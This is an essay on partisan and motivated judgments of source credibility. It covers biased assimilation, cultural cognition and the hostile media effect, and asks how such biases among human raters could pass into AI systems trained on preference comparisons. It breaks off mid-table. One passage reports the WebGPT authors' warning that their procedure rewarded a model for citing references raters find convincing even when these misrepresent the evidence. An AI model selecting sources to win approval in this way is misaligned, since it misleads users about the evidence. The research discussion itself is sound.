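# Partisan and motivated judgments of source credibility, and their effect on human ratings of AI answers

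## How people rate AI answers, and where trust in sources enters

People tend to trust sources that agree with them and find fault with sources that do not. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied this habit mostly among readers and viewers of political news, where it affects which outlets people believe and how they interpret reports they dislike. It now also matters for AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the companies that build them use human judgments of AI answers in training, and many of those answers cite news outlets, research institutes and government pages. If the people judging the answers favour sources that suit their politics, an AI system could come to favour the same sources.

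Researchers have often measured how partisanship affects news readers' trust in sources. They know less about how far these findings apply to people who rate AI answers, and less still about whether training on those ratings passes a partisan preference for certain sources on to the model.

### From a question to a trained model

Someone might ask an AI system whether concealed-carry laws, the American state laws that allow people to carry a hidden gun in public, reduce crime. This is a contested topic, meaning one on which large political groups disagree about facts, values or both. Supporters of looser laws argue that guns in public deter crime by making confrontations riskier for criminals. Opponents argue that they lead to more conflict and violence. *Guns in Public*, from the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research institute in New York State, includes both arguments.

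The system usually needs to look something up. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, describes how the company's Claude models do this. The model determines from the question whether a search is needed, and Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results. This cycle can repeat several times before the model writes an answer with citations. Each citation includes a web address, a page title and a quoted passage, so a reader can generally tell who published the source. OpenAI's models can also open a page and look for a passage in it, and the company's longest searches often draw on hundreds of sources.

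A rater is a person who scores or compares AI answers, and developers use those judgments to train or evaluate a model. Raters usually make preference comparisons, in which they see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public version, described in *Search Arena*, for seven weeks and collected 12,652 votes. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models with web search side by side, and voted. AI companies also pay for this work. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes hiring workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks, and Google (2026) lists human-preference data in its summary of Gemini's training data.

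People are inconsistent when they assign numerical scores, and according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), asking them which of two outputs is better is a way to handle that. These comparisons still depend a good deal on personal taste. When three experts judged 100 of the *Search Arena* pairs, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

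People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer and to score answers no rater has seen. Developers then adjust the answering model to earn higher scores, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as essentially making preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. They can also have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. They may then repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Some newer methods still rely on raters' comparisons but use them to adjust the answering model directly, without a reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

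A comparison normally records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the data don't distinguish a vote for the more accurate answer from a vote for the one whose publisher the rater finds more agreeable. For *WebGPT*, an early web-searching system, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected fuller notes from their raters but trained only on the verdicts of better, worse or equally good.

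### Two answers, two publishers

Suppose the system gives two answers to the concealed-carry question. Both conclude that the research leans against the idea that looser carry laws reduce crime, and both support this with a quoted passage from a news article. The only difference is that answer A cites CNN and answer B cites Fox News. Both articles are invented.

CNN and Fox News are a natural choice because Democrats and Republicans have nearly opposite levels of trust in them. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* reports a March 2025 survey that asked 9,482 US adults about 30 outlets, online or by interview. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it; among Republicans, 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. In the same survey, 56% of Republicans trusted Fox News and 64% of Democrats distrusted it. A congenial source is one whose reputation or conclusions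 fit a person's own political side or beliefs. CNN is congenial for many Democrats, and Fox News is for many Republicans.

A publisher's name alone can affect which of two answers a rater prefers, depending on the rater's politics. Some Democrats will pick the answer that cites CNN because they trust that outlet, and some Republicans will pick the one that cites Fox News for the same reason. This comparison resembles a label-swap experiment, in which researchers show people identical content under randomly assigned publisher names, so any difference in the ratings must come from the name.

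Even a modest preference of this kind can affect the overall result. Suppose 100 raters, 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans, compare two equally good answers, and Answer A cites the outlet Democrats favour. Forty per cent of each group vote for their side's outlet, and everyone else, seeing no difference, votes at random. Answer A then gets 28 votes from loyal Democrats, about 21 from the other Democrats and about 9 from the other Republicans, so it wins by roughly 58 to 42. With a balanced pool, in which developers choose or weight raters so that opposed political sides count equally, the expected result is 50 to 50. This removes the lean but does not show which outlet reports more accurately. Another remedy is bridging, which scores content by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, so support from only one side would do little to raise an answer's score.

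A rater's opinion of the conclusion can also affect ratings, separately from trust in the source. In this pair, it cannot directly favour either answer because both reach the same conclusion, although a rater who disagreed with that conclusion might mark both down if scoring them one at a time. But two AI answers to the same question often disagree. If B instead concluded that looser carry laws deter crime, a rater who already believed this would have a reason to prefer B, whoever published the article. The rater may also think better of Fox News for publishing it.

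That rater may be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means processing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true. Or the rater may be doing Bayesian updating, which means using the rules of probability to revise a prior belief according to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true or false. Someone with good grounds for a view may reasonably suspect a source that contradicts it, much as a cook suspects a thermometer that reads warm in the freezer. Both processes can lead to a vote for B, so we can't tell from the vote alone which one occurred.

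When an answer cites several sources, raters can also judge whether the set as a whole draws fairly on both sides. People who disagree about guns are likely to disagree about this too, and opposed partisans often each see the same coverage as biased against their own side, a tendency known as the hostile media effect. OpenAI tells developers that inline citations show only the most relevant references and that the full list of pages a model consulted is often longer. A rater who sees six links therefore cannot tell whether the model also read a page that pointed the other way and left it out. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded a model for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not give a fair account of the evidence.

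A rater's party is a rough guide to how they will judge a source's claims. A partisan, someone attached to a political side, may also hold a strong view on one issue that goes against that side. Many police officials, for example, have opposed laws that let people carry guns without a permit, according to the Rockefeller Institute. A Republican police chief who opposes these laws may trust Fox News and still reject a Fox article praising looser carry laws. A Democrat who carries a gun for protection could likewise trust CNN and reject a CNN article that favors stricter ones. Pew Research Center sorted people by party, grouping independents with the party they lean toward, so its figures show each party's trust in publishers but don't directly measure views on carry laws. A pool of raters with equal numbers from each party could still lean one way on guns.

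### Credibility is not accuracy

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy a person judges a source to be, while accuracy is whether what the source reports is true. The two may be related, but a rater can judge only credibility from the name on a link.

Answers about concealed carry can be checked against research. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) summarised its literature review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, which has been in its fourth edition since July 2024. The summary reported supportive evidence that "shall-issue" laws, under which officials must grant a carry permit to anyone who meets the legal requirements, increase firearm violence. The Rockefeller Institute likewise found that past studies generally link looser carry laws to more violent crime, but most of those studies group permitless carry with shall-issue laws, so the evidence on permitless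 carry is less direct. The original answers A and B are equally sound as reports of this research. Their accuracy doesn't depend on whether the source is CNN or Fox News, or on the reader's party.

Experiments show that people's trust in AI answers can easily change when the answers' accuracy does not. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a sample chosen to represent US adults, with 4,927 people across all conditions. Participants rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed that an answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, so even the accuracy item measured opinion. Adding reference links raised trust on average, even when the links were broken or made up.

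Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, similarly found that citations raised trust in a commercial chatbot's answers even when the researchers had attached them at random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have exposed the bad ones, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

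Actual preference votes show the same pattern. Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 800 conversations and used a language model to label whether each cited page supported the sentence citing it. Irrelevant citations were associated with more votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with estimated weights of 0.27 and 0.29. The analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways, but the similar weights suggest that voters did not routinely open the links.

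The kind of source also made some difference. Answers that cited community platforms, social media or technical sites such as Stack Overflow tended to do better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did worse. When the researchers looked at the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often long and only loosely relevant, or too old for a question about current events. These problems could explain the votes without any distrust of Wikipedia, so a vote against an answer is weak evidence of distrust in its source.

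Raters have good reason to rely on a publisher's reputation. To check the concealed-carry claim properly, a rater would have to read statistical studies of crime across American states and judge whether the researchers had separated the law's effect from everything else that changed at the time. Few people can do that, and nobody can do it for every pair of answers in a day's work. This is why Nakano and colleagues required their system to supply references, since it is far easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than to judge the claim from scratch. But the rater still has to decide whether to believe the passage. The publisher's reputation is the easiest evidence to use, and it is often decent evidence. However, the Pew figures show that Democrats and Republicans disagree about which publishers to trust, most sharply over outlets like CNN and Fox News.

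### From news readers to raters

Findings about partisan trust in news sources may carry over to ratings of AI answers, because raters are drawn from the same public as news readers and see links to the same outlets. But raters have a different task. News readers choose an outlet and can stop reading it, whereas paid raters work through assigned questions, often under written instructions, and see the publisher as a small link beside text that an AI system wrote. The instructions might suppress partisan habits, or the difficulty of the task might make raters rely on familiar names more than they would at home.

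In Li and Aral's study, the effect of reference links on trust in AI answers varied widely by topic. Links significantly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. People with settled views on guns, for example, may ignore links, or the sources may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', leaving little average effect. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it varied whether the links were valid but not which sources they pointed to.

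*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tests partisanship more directly. In two experiments, people discussed true and false political headlines with chatbots that the researchers had given a political leaning. The chatbots shifted people's trust in the headlines whether or not the chatbot's politics matched the user's. A perceived match mattered only for headlines far from the user's own politics. For those headlines, a check by an ideologically distant chatbot raised trust less, and a check by a more moderate one raised it more. This partisan effect is narrower than it would be if people simply trusted their own side. The experiments varied the politics of the chatbot, not of a publisher it cited, and participants judged how far to trust a headline rather than which of two answers was better.

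## How agreement with a conclusion raises trust in its source

A rater who already believes that looser concealed-carry laws deter crime may think better of whoever publishes evidence for that view. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this effect on ordinary readers in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, one of the best-known experiments on the subject, which used concealed carry as a topic. They wanted to explain why the public disagrees sharply about facts on which most expert scientists agree, and concluded that people more readily count someone as an expert when that person's conclusions suit their values.

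### One expert, two opinions

Kahan and colleagues sorted about 1,500 US adults by their values rather than their party, using two scales. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and measures whether people accept clear ranks of authority and status or want to level them. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism and measures whether they think people should look after themselves or society should look after everyone.

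On this theory, hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental dangers, because taking them seriously would mean restricting business and industry. Egalitarian communitarians already distrust business and industry, so they find the same dangers easy to believe. The two groups also tend to disagree about guns, which the first associates with self-reliance and the second with violence. These groups overlap only partly with Republicans and Democrats.

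In the experiment, participants imagined that a friend planned to read a book on a disputed issue and wanted to know whether its author was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert". The three invented authors wrote about climate change, nuclear waste and concealed carry. Each had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Participants also read an excerpt from the book, and the researchers randomly assigned the position it took. Some people read that the risk was high and well established, and others that it was low or that the evidence was unsettled.

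When the climate author said that humans were dangerously warming the planet, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When the same man called the evidence unsettled, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. The groups also disagreed about whether the authors writing on nuclear waste and concealed carry were experts. Each author's credentials were the same whichever position he took, so the differences must come from how each group reacted to the position.

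Habits like this could distort a person's idea of what experts think. Suppose someone hears from 80 climate scientists who call warming a serious risk and 20 who don't. If he accepts a quarter of the first group as real experts and nine in ten of the second, he counts 20 experts on one side and 18 on the other, and concludes that the experts are divided. In the survey part of their study, Kahan and colleagues found that people's values predicted what they thought most scientists believed.

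The experiment closely resembles what a rater does when an AI answer names an unfamiliar researcher or institute. Like the participants, the rater sees a few credentials and a claim, and can rarely check either. But the participants judged a single author on a question chosen to divide them, and they did not have to choose between two answers. A rater working through ordinary questions would see far fewer divisive claims.

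### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Three decades earlier, psychologists had seen a similar pattern in judgments of research. For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't.

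One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so students could not favour a conclusion just because it came with the better method. The students then rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) give the original ratings alongside those from their own exact replication, run online in 2014 with 118 people.

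| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, Lord and colleagues | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, Lord and colleagues | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, Guess and Coppock | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, Guess and Coppock | −0.6 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, both sides gave higher ratings to the study that agreed with them and found it more convincing. This is called biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's views more easily than equally good evidence that doesn't. People can show this bias even when they rate both studies negatively, as the original opponents did. They gave the study that agreed with them a slightly negative mark and the other a much lower one.

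The order of events in the 1979 experiment suggests how this happens. Students first saw a card with only a study's result, and both groups reported moving a little toward whatever the study had found. They then read a longer description of the method, along with criticisms and the researchers' replies. After reading it, supporters of the death penalty reported that the study finding no deterrence had left them more in favour of it than before. The extra detail seems to have given them something to argue with. In the 2014 repeat, however, people hardly moved toward an unwelcome result even at the first stage, so this sequence is less certain than the findings on ratings.

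Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, propose that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, readers judge it right away. If it conflicts with them, readers search their memory for anything that would undermine it, and what they find counts against the argument. Disconfirmation bias is this extra effort to refute what one already disbelieves.

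In one experiment, 54 University of Michigan students judged short arguments for and against positions on seven issues. They had given their own opinions on the issues four to six weeks earlier. Their instructions were to judge only whether each conclusion followed from its premise, regardless of whether they thought it was true. On five of the seven issues, the students still rated arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as arguments they agreed with, and took longer to read them. When they later listed their thoughts about the conclusions they opposed, they mostly wrote rebuttals.

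On three issues, the students listed significantly more thoughts after a disagreeable conclusion than after an agreeable one. This fits a deliberate search better than the simpler explanation that people know more arguments for their own side, so what comes to mind favours it. If that were the reason, they should have listed about as many thoughts in both cases. The bias did not appear for the death sentence for minors or for blood-alcohol checks. The arguments on those issues got low ratings in general, so perhaps there was little to gain from attacking them.

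Telling people to be fair did not remove the bias from their judgments of political arguments either. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments with 126 and 136 Stony Brook University students, using real arguments about gun control and affirmative action from parties and campaign groups. They repeatedly asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger.

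This effect was clearest among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue. In most of the tests, students with little knowledge or weak opinions showed little or no bias. On average, students spent only a second or two longer reading arguments they disagreed with, a difference just short of statistical significance, but knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent about four to seven seconds longer. In the second experiment, students also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments, and almost all their thoughts about the ones they disagreed with were criticisms.

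In another task, the students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. Those who knew the most about politics picked arguments from like-minded groups 70–75% of the time, although they had been asked to view the material even-handedly. Raters don't usually choose which answers they see, but they do choose which links to open. If they behave like these students, they will more often open links from like-minded groups.

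A reader can also dismiss an argument by dismissing the person who made it, which is much easier than refuting it, particularly on technical subjects. Most people couldn't find a mistake in a professor's analysis of temperature records, but they can still decide that the professor isn't a real expert. That would explain the low ratings authors received in Kahan and colleagues' experiment. But the experiment measured only how participants rated the author, not their reasoning. Some may have searched for reasons to reject him, while others may have quickly guessed that someone who got the answer wrong could not know much.

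### Whether the evidence drives people apart

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence makes both sides more extreme, but this has held up less well than their finding of biased ratings. They asked students to report how far their views had shifted, and people may be poor judges of that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarization in the changes people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that polarization is real but infrequent.

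The original design also had no control group. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly assigning people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty. Both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they received. But the 118 people who read one study on each side, as in 1979, gave the biased ratings in the table above and reported that their views had become more extreme.

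Taber and Lodge, by contrast, measured students' attitudes with a six-question scale before and after they rated arguments, and found that knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions became more extreme. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme. Taber and Lodge suggest that their campaign material may have provoked stronger feelings than the dry research summaries in other studies. But they had no comparison group that read nothing, so their result is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison would be.

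A person can rate a study as poor and still move toward its conclusion. That change in belief matters more for persuasion, but the rating matters more for training an AI system, because developers collect ratings. The best-replicated finding in this line of research, that people rate a study more highly when they agree with its conclusion, is therefore also the most relevant to AI raters, even though none of these participants rated AI answers.

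The difference between judging and believing also matters in a long dispute over Kahan's theory that people discount experts they disagree with. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) argue that the theory predicts that telling people nearly all climate scientists agree will push opposed groups further apart, and that this has mostly not happened. In their earlier experiment with 1,104 people, a short message about the consensus raised the average estimate of the share of scientists who agree by 12.8 percentage points. They call this estimate a "gateway belief" because they think changing it leads people to change their other beliefs about climate change, and then to support action.

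Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed their data and disputed the later steps. People who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their own beliefs about climate change or in their support for action. Kahan argued that the original statistical model was misspecified and had obscured this.

van der Linden and colleagues replied that Kahan had compared only people's final answers, whereas they had compared how much each person changed. By their measure, the message did increase worry and the belief that humans cause climate change. They added that the control group had only 115 people, against 989 who saw some version of the message, which made real effects harder to detect.

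They also pointed to a much larger experiment, with 6,301 people. They had posted its results in 2016, before Kahan's criticism appeared, and also report them in *The Gateway Belief Model*. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 percentage points among people who saw the message and by 0.6 in the control group. The belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the control group. Both differences are statistically clear, but the second is small. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) later tested a consensus message on its own and inside a news article, with 1,048 people. Both versions raised estimates of agreement, and neither changed other attitudes to climate change, though a study of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the one on belief in the larger experiment.

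Van der Linden and colleagues have the stronger case on the narrow question of polarization. People across the political spectrum generally accept the message and update their view of what scientists think. Kahan's doubts about how much else changes also seem reasonable. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a message could backfire among some people with extremely motivated beliefs, and that cultural and cognitive influences can act together.

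None of this overturns the experiment with the invented authors, because a consensus message reports a number without naming a particular expert to accept or reject. Someone might believe that 97% of climate scientists agree and still think poorly of the next one they read. People may therefore react differently to "most researchers agree" in an AI answer than to a single named professor, but nobody in this dispute tested this.

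### Scientists judging science

Training in research may not protect people from these habits, which matters to developers who would hire specialists for difficult questions. Mahoney (1977) tested this in *Publication Prejudices* by sending a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for a journal of behavioural psychology, 67 of whom returned a review. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether giving children prizes for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behavioural psychologists generally rejected that idea, because using rewards was central to their work.

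All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but the results differed. In one version, rewards did no harm, and in another, the labels on the graph were switched so that rewards appeared harmful. The reviewers' ratings of the methods, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 4.2 when the results suited behavioural psychology and 2.4 when they didn't. Their average recommendation fell from acceptance with moderate revisions to somewhere between major revisions and rejection. Ratings of the topic's relevance barely changed, so the reviewers had not marked down every aspect of the paper.

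Mahoney's manuscript also contained an unintentional mistake. It said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve children. Three of the 12 reviewers who read agreeable results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read disagreeable results.

These are small groups, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for instead of asking them. Still, the reviewers who disliked the results were right about the mistake, and their suspicion made them better at finding it, while the others missed it. A rater comparing two AI answers could likewise find a real error in the answer he dislikes and miss an equally serious one in the other, so that his preference would be biased even though each of his criticisms was correct.

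Reviewers also agreed with one another much less than they expected. They predicted a correlation of about 0.69 between different reviewers' ratings of the methods, but the actual correlation was 0.03. The manuscript gave no author or institution, so blind review did not prevent these problems. Hiding the publisher from a rater would likewise leave the conclusion visible.

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler found a similar effect in 1993, in experiments with 297 advanced science graduate students and with practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over paranormal research. They rated reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their views. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. Koehler thought some of this might be defensible, because a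 surprising result can reasonably suggest that something went wrong in a study.

Knowledge seems to help people find real faults, but also to give them more to say against whatever they dislike. Taber and Lodge use the second effect to explain the stronger bias among their most knowledgeable students. Those students knew about politics but had no special expertise in gun research. Mahoney and Koehler studied specialists, but had no comparison group of ordinary readers judging the same reports. Their results show that specialists have the bias, but not whether they have more or less of it than other people.

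### Liberals and conservatives

Both sides in American politics tend to think the other is more biased. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared the two by combining 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. It measured the tendency to judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's own political side. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average effect was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, too close to count as a difference. The pattern held across political topics and different kinds of study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*.

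Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion, arguing that researchers had designed most of these experiments for other purposes and had picked issues and materials on which both sides were likely to show bias. An average over such experiments would show equal bias whether or not the two sides are equally biased in everyday life. They also argued that it can be rational to judge a claim partly by what one already believes, in which case the experiments had not measured bias.

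Ditto and colleagues answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered issues at the centre of current political conflict. They argued that a fair comparison needs conditions in which both sides have similar reasons and opportunities to be biased. They also said they had chosen studies in which rational updating was a less likely explanation.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare. The experiments are good evidence that liberals and conservatives respond alike when the material threatens both sides about equally. They are weaker evidence about which side meets more threatening material, or believes more false things, in ordinary life. Human ratings of AI answers also depend on which questions are asked. If most of the contested questions have answers that are awkward for one party, raters from that party will have more occasions to mark down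 a good answer, even if all raters are equally prone to bias. Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not correct for this.

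## Why both sides see bias in neutral coverage

Both sides of a dispute often complain that a balanced report is biased against them. This is surprising given an earlier study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which students read mixed research on the death penalty and each side found support in it for its own view. If people read the news in the same way, both sides should think a balanced report favours them. Ross and Lepper investigated this discrepancy a few years later with Robert Vallone, in the experiment that established the hostile media effect.

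### The Beirut broadcasts

Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, first surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone three days before the 1980 US presidential election. Two-thirds thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. But these voters had not all seen the same coverage, so after the election the researchers gave supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan the same articles to read. These readers showed no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few felt strongly about either man, and most had lost interest in the election.

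The researchers needed an issue that people still cared about, so they chose American television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city, Lebanese militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps. American television journalists examined how far Israel was responsible. Within six weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, including members of pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Of these, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 mixed or neutral. On average, the pro-Israeli students gave Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students gave it 57%.

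Everyone watched the same 36 minutes of news from ABC, CBS and NBC, usually in small groups that mixed the three camps, and then filled in a questionnaire.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
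| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the programmes were biased against it and that the editors personally disagreed with it. The pro-Israeli students also expected most neutral viewers to turn against Israel, while the pro-Arab students expected far fewer to do so. Partisans would presumably like to think that neutral viewers would agree with them, so wishful thinking does not easily explain these pessimistic forecasts.

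The experiment doesn't prove that the broadcasts were neutral, because the researchers had no independent measure of fairness. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, but Vallone and colleagues warned against using them as the standard of fairness. American opinion generally favoured Israel, and self-described neutrals may have leaned that way too. The neutral students who knew most about the conflict gave ratings about midway between the two sides. Still, the same broadcasts can't have been biased overall both for and against Israel, so at least one side was wrong.

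Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. They also tended to be the most emotionally involved, which makes the two influences hard to separate, but knowledge was consistently the better predictor. A likely reason is that people who know a subject well can think of more that a short report left out. Specialists who rate AI answers could react the same way, since someone who knows the research on gun laws can always name a study that an answer with six links omitted.

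### How fair coverage comes to look unfair

Vallone and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. In the first, partisans agree about what a report contains but apply different standards of fairness. If people on each side believe that nine-tenths of the good evidence supports their own position, both will think that a report giving each side half the space is badly slanted. Years of biased assimilation could leave both sides sincerely believing that the evidence favors them.

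The second mechanism is that partisans perceive or remember different content. Pro-Arab students' estimate of how often the broadcasts mentioned Israel favourably was more than twice as high as pro-Israeli students' estimate, which suggests this happened.

To test whether the second mechanism could explain everything, the researchers adjusted statistically for how favourable each student thought the content was. The two sides still disagreed strongly about bias, which suggests that both mechanisms operated. But the students described the content only after watching, and in rough percentages, so their answers could reflect differences in what they noticed, what they remembered, or how they counted what they remembered.

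Later researchers treated these as separate possibilities. A chapter on the effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes three mechanisms. Suppose a balanced article about concealed carry mentions that a state issued 200,000 permits last year, and a gun-rights supporter thinks the article is hostile.

- **Selective recall:** he remembers the arguments against looser laws better than those in favour.
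- **Selective categorization:** he remembers everything, but takes the number of permits as a criticism when the writer meant it as background.
- **Different standards:** he agrees that the article is evenly split, but thinks a fair one would have given his opponents less room.

Selective recall has the least support. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2007) reviewed earlier experiments and found no evidence that hostile perceptions come from noticing or remembering different items. They wrote that more recent research suggests partisans remember the same content but categorize it differently.

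The evidence on categorization is less consistent. In *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994) showed people on both sides of two issues television coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and of abortion. Partisans on the Middle East again thought the coverage was biased against them, while partisans on abortion did so much less consistently. But when people classified particular items, they tended to count them as favourable to their own side, which should have made the coverage seem more favourable. According to the *Handbook* chapter, later experiments with a stricter test supported selective categorization over different standards. Selective categorization is therefore probably the best single explanation for now, but the 1994 result is a reason to doubt that it works the same way on every issue.

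Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken also found that judgments of hostile bias depended on what people already believed about media bias. People who expect bias can see it without reading a report closely. The *Handbook* chapter uses this to explain why American Republicans see hostile bias more often than Democrats do: conservative leaders have long complained about liberal media, and Republicans repeat the complaint to one another. People also generalise from a few stories to the media as a whole. A rater who dislikes the first few answers about guns might therefore expect bias in the next one.

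The mechanisms may need different remedies in AI ratings. If raters mistake neutral sentences for hostile ones, a list showing how many sources support each side might correct the mistake. But if they think a fair answer would mostly cite their side, the same list would only confirm their complaint.

### Reach and involvement

None of this explains why partisans find support in mixed research but hostility in mixed news. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, Gunther and Schmitt (2004) looked for the conditions that produce each reaction. They gave people with opposing interests the same text about genetically modified food, telling some that it came from a national newspaper and others that it was a college student's essay.

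According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, neutral readers thought the newspaper version of the text was fair. Biotechnology researchers thought it was biased against genetically modified food, while members of a cooperative that opposed such food thought it favoured the industry. When partisans believed they were reading a student's essay, they no longer thought the text was biased against their side, and on some measures they thought it leaned their way.

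One explanation is reach, the size of the audience a reader thinks a text will have. On this account, people judge a student's essay only against their own opinions and look for support in it, but they judge a newspaper article partly by how it might affect other readers, whom they imagine to be easily misled.

A journalist and a student differ in more than audience size, so Gunther and Liebhart (2006) looked at both authorship and reach. Jia and Liu (2021) report in *Algorithmic or Human Source?* that hostile perceptions were stronger with a journalist than with a student, and with a large audience than with a small one. Gunther and Liebhart acknowledged that readers might simply have trusted the student more. Other results in the *Handbook* chapter are easier to attribute to reach. People perceived a national newspaper less favourably than a regional one, although both employ professional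 journalists. During one election campaign, hostile perceptions weakened as the race became less close, perhaps because people who expected to win worried less about what others were reading.

Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found that the hostile media effect was stronger among people who cared more about the issue, but still present among those who cared less. They found no evidence that it differed between newspapers and television, or between experiments and surveys. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes the average effect as small to moderate. Many of the experiments recruited members of interest groups, and those that classified ordinary people by the strength of their opinions generally found weaker effects.

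Researchers also disagree about which kind of involvement makes people see hostile bias. Students in South Korea saw more of it when an issue touched their values, but not when it only had consequences for them. Another experiment linked hostile perceptions to identifying with a group, and found that people with extreme opinions saw coverage more favourably. Developers looking for those most prone to the effect might therefore learn more by asking raters which groups they belong to than how strongly they support gun control.

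### When the coverage really does lean

AI answers, like news reports, are often somewhat slanted. Both sides may agree on the direction of the slant, but the side it hurts thinks it is larger. Researchers call this the relative hostile media effect.

Jia and Liu tested this in January 2021 with 511 Americans recruited online. Each person read 15 headlines about Donald Trump (five critical, five neutral and five favourable) with a byline naming a staff reporter, an algorithm or both. The researchers had used a language model to rewrite real headlines with a different slant. Participants rated each headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour).

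| Headlines | Trump's opponents, human byline | Trump's supporters, human byline | Trump's opponents, algorithm byline | Trump's supporters, algorithm byline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | −1.98 | −2.91 | −1.95 | −3.02 |
| Neutral | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.51 | −0.37 |
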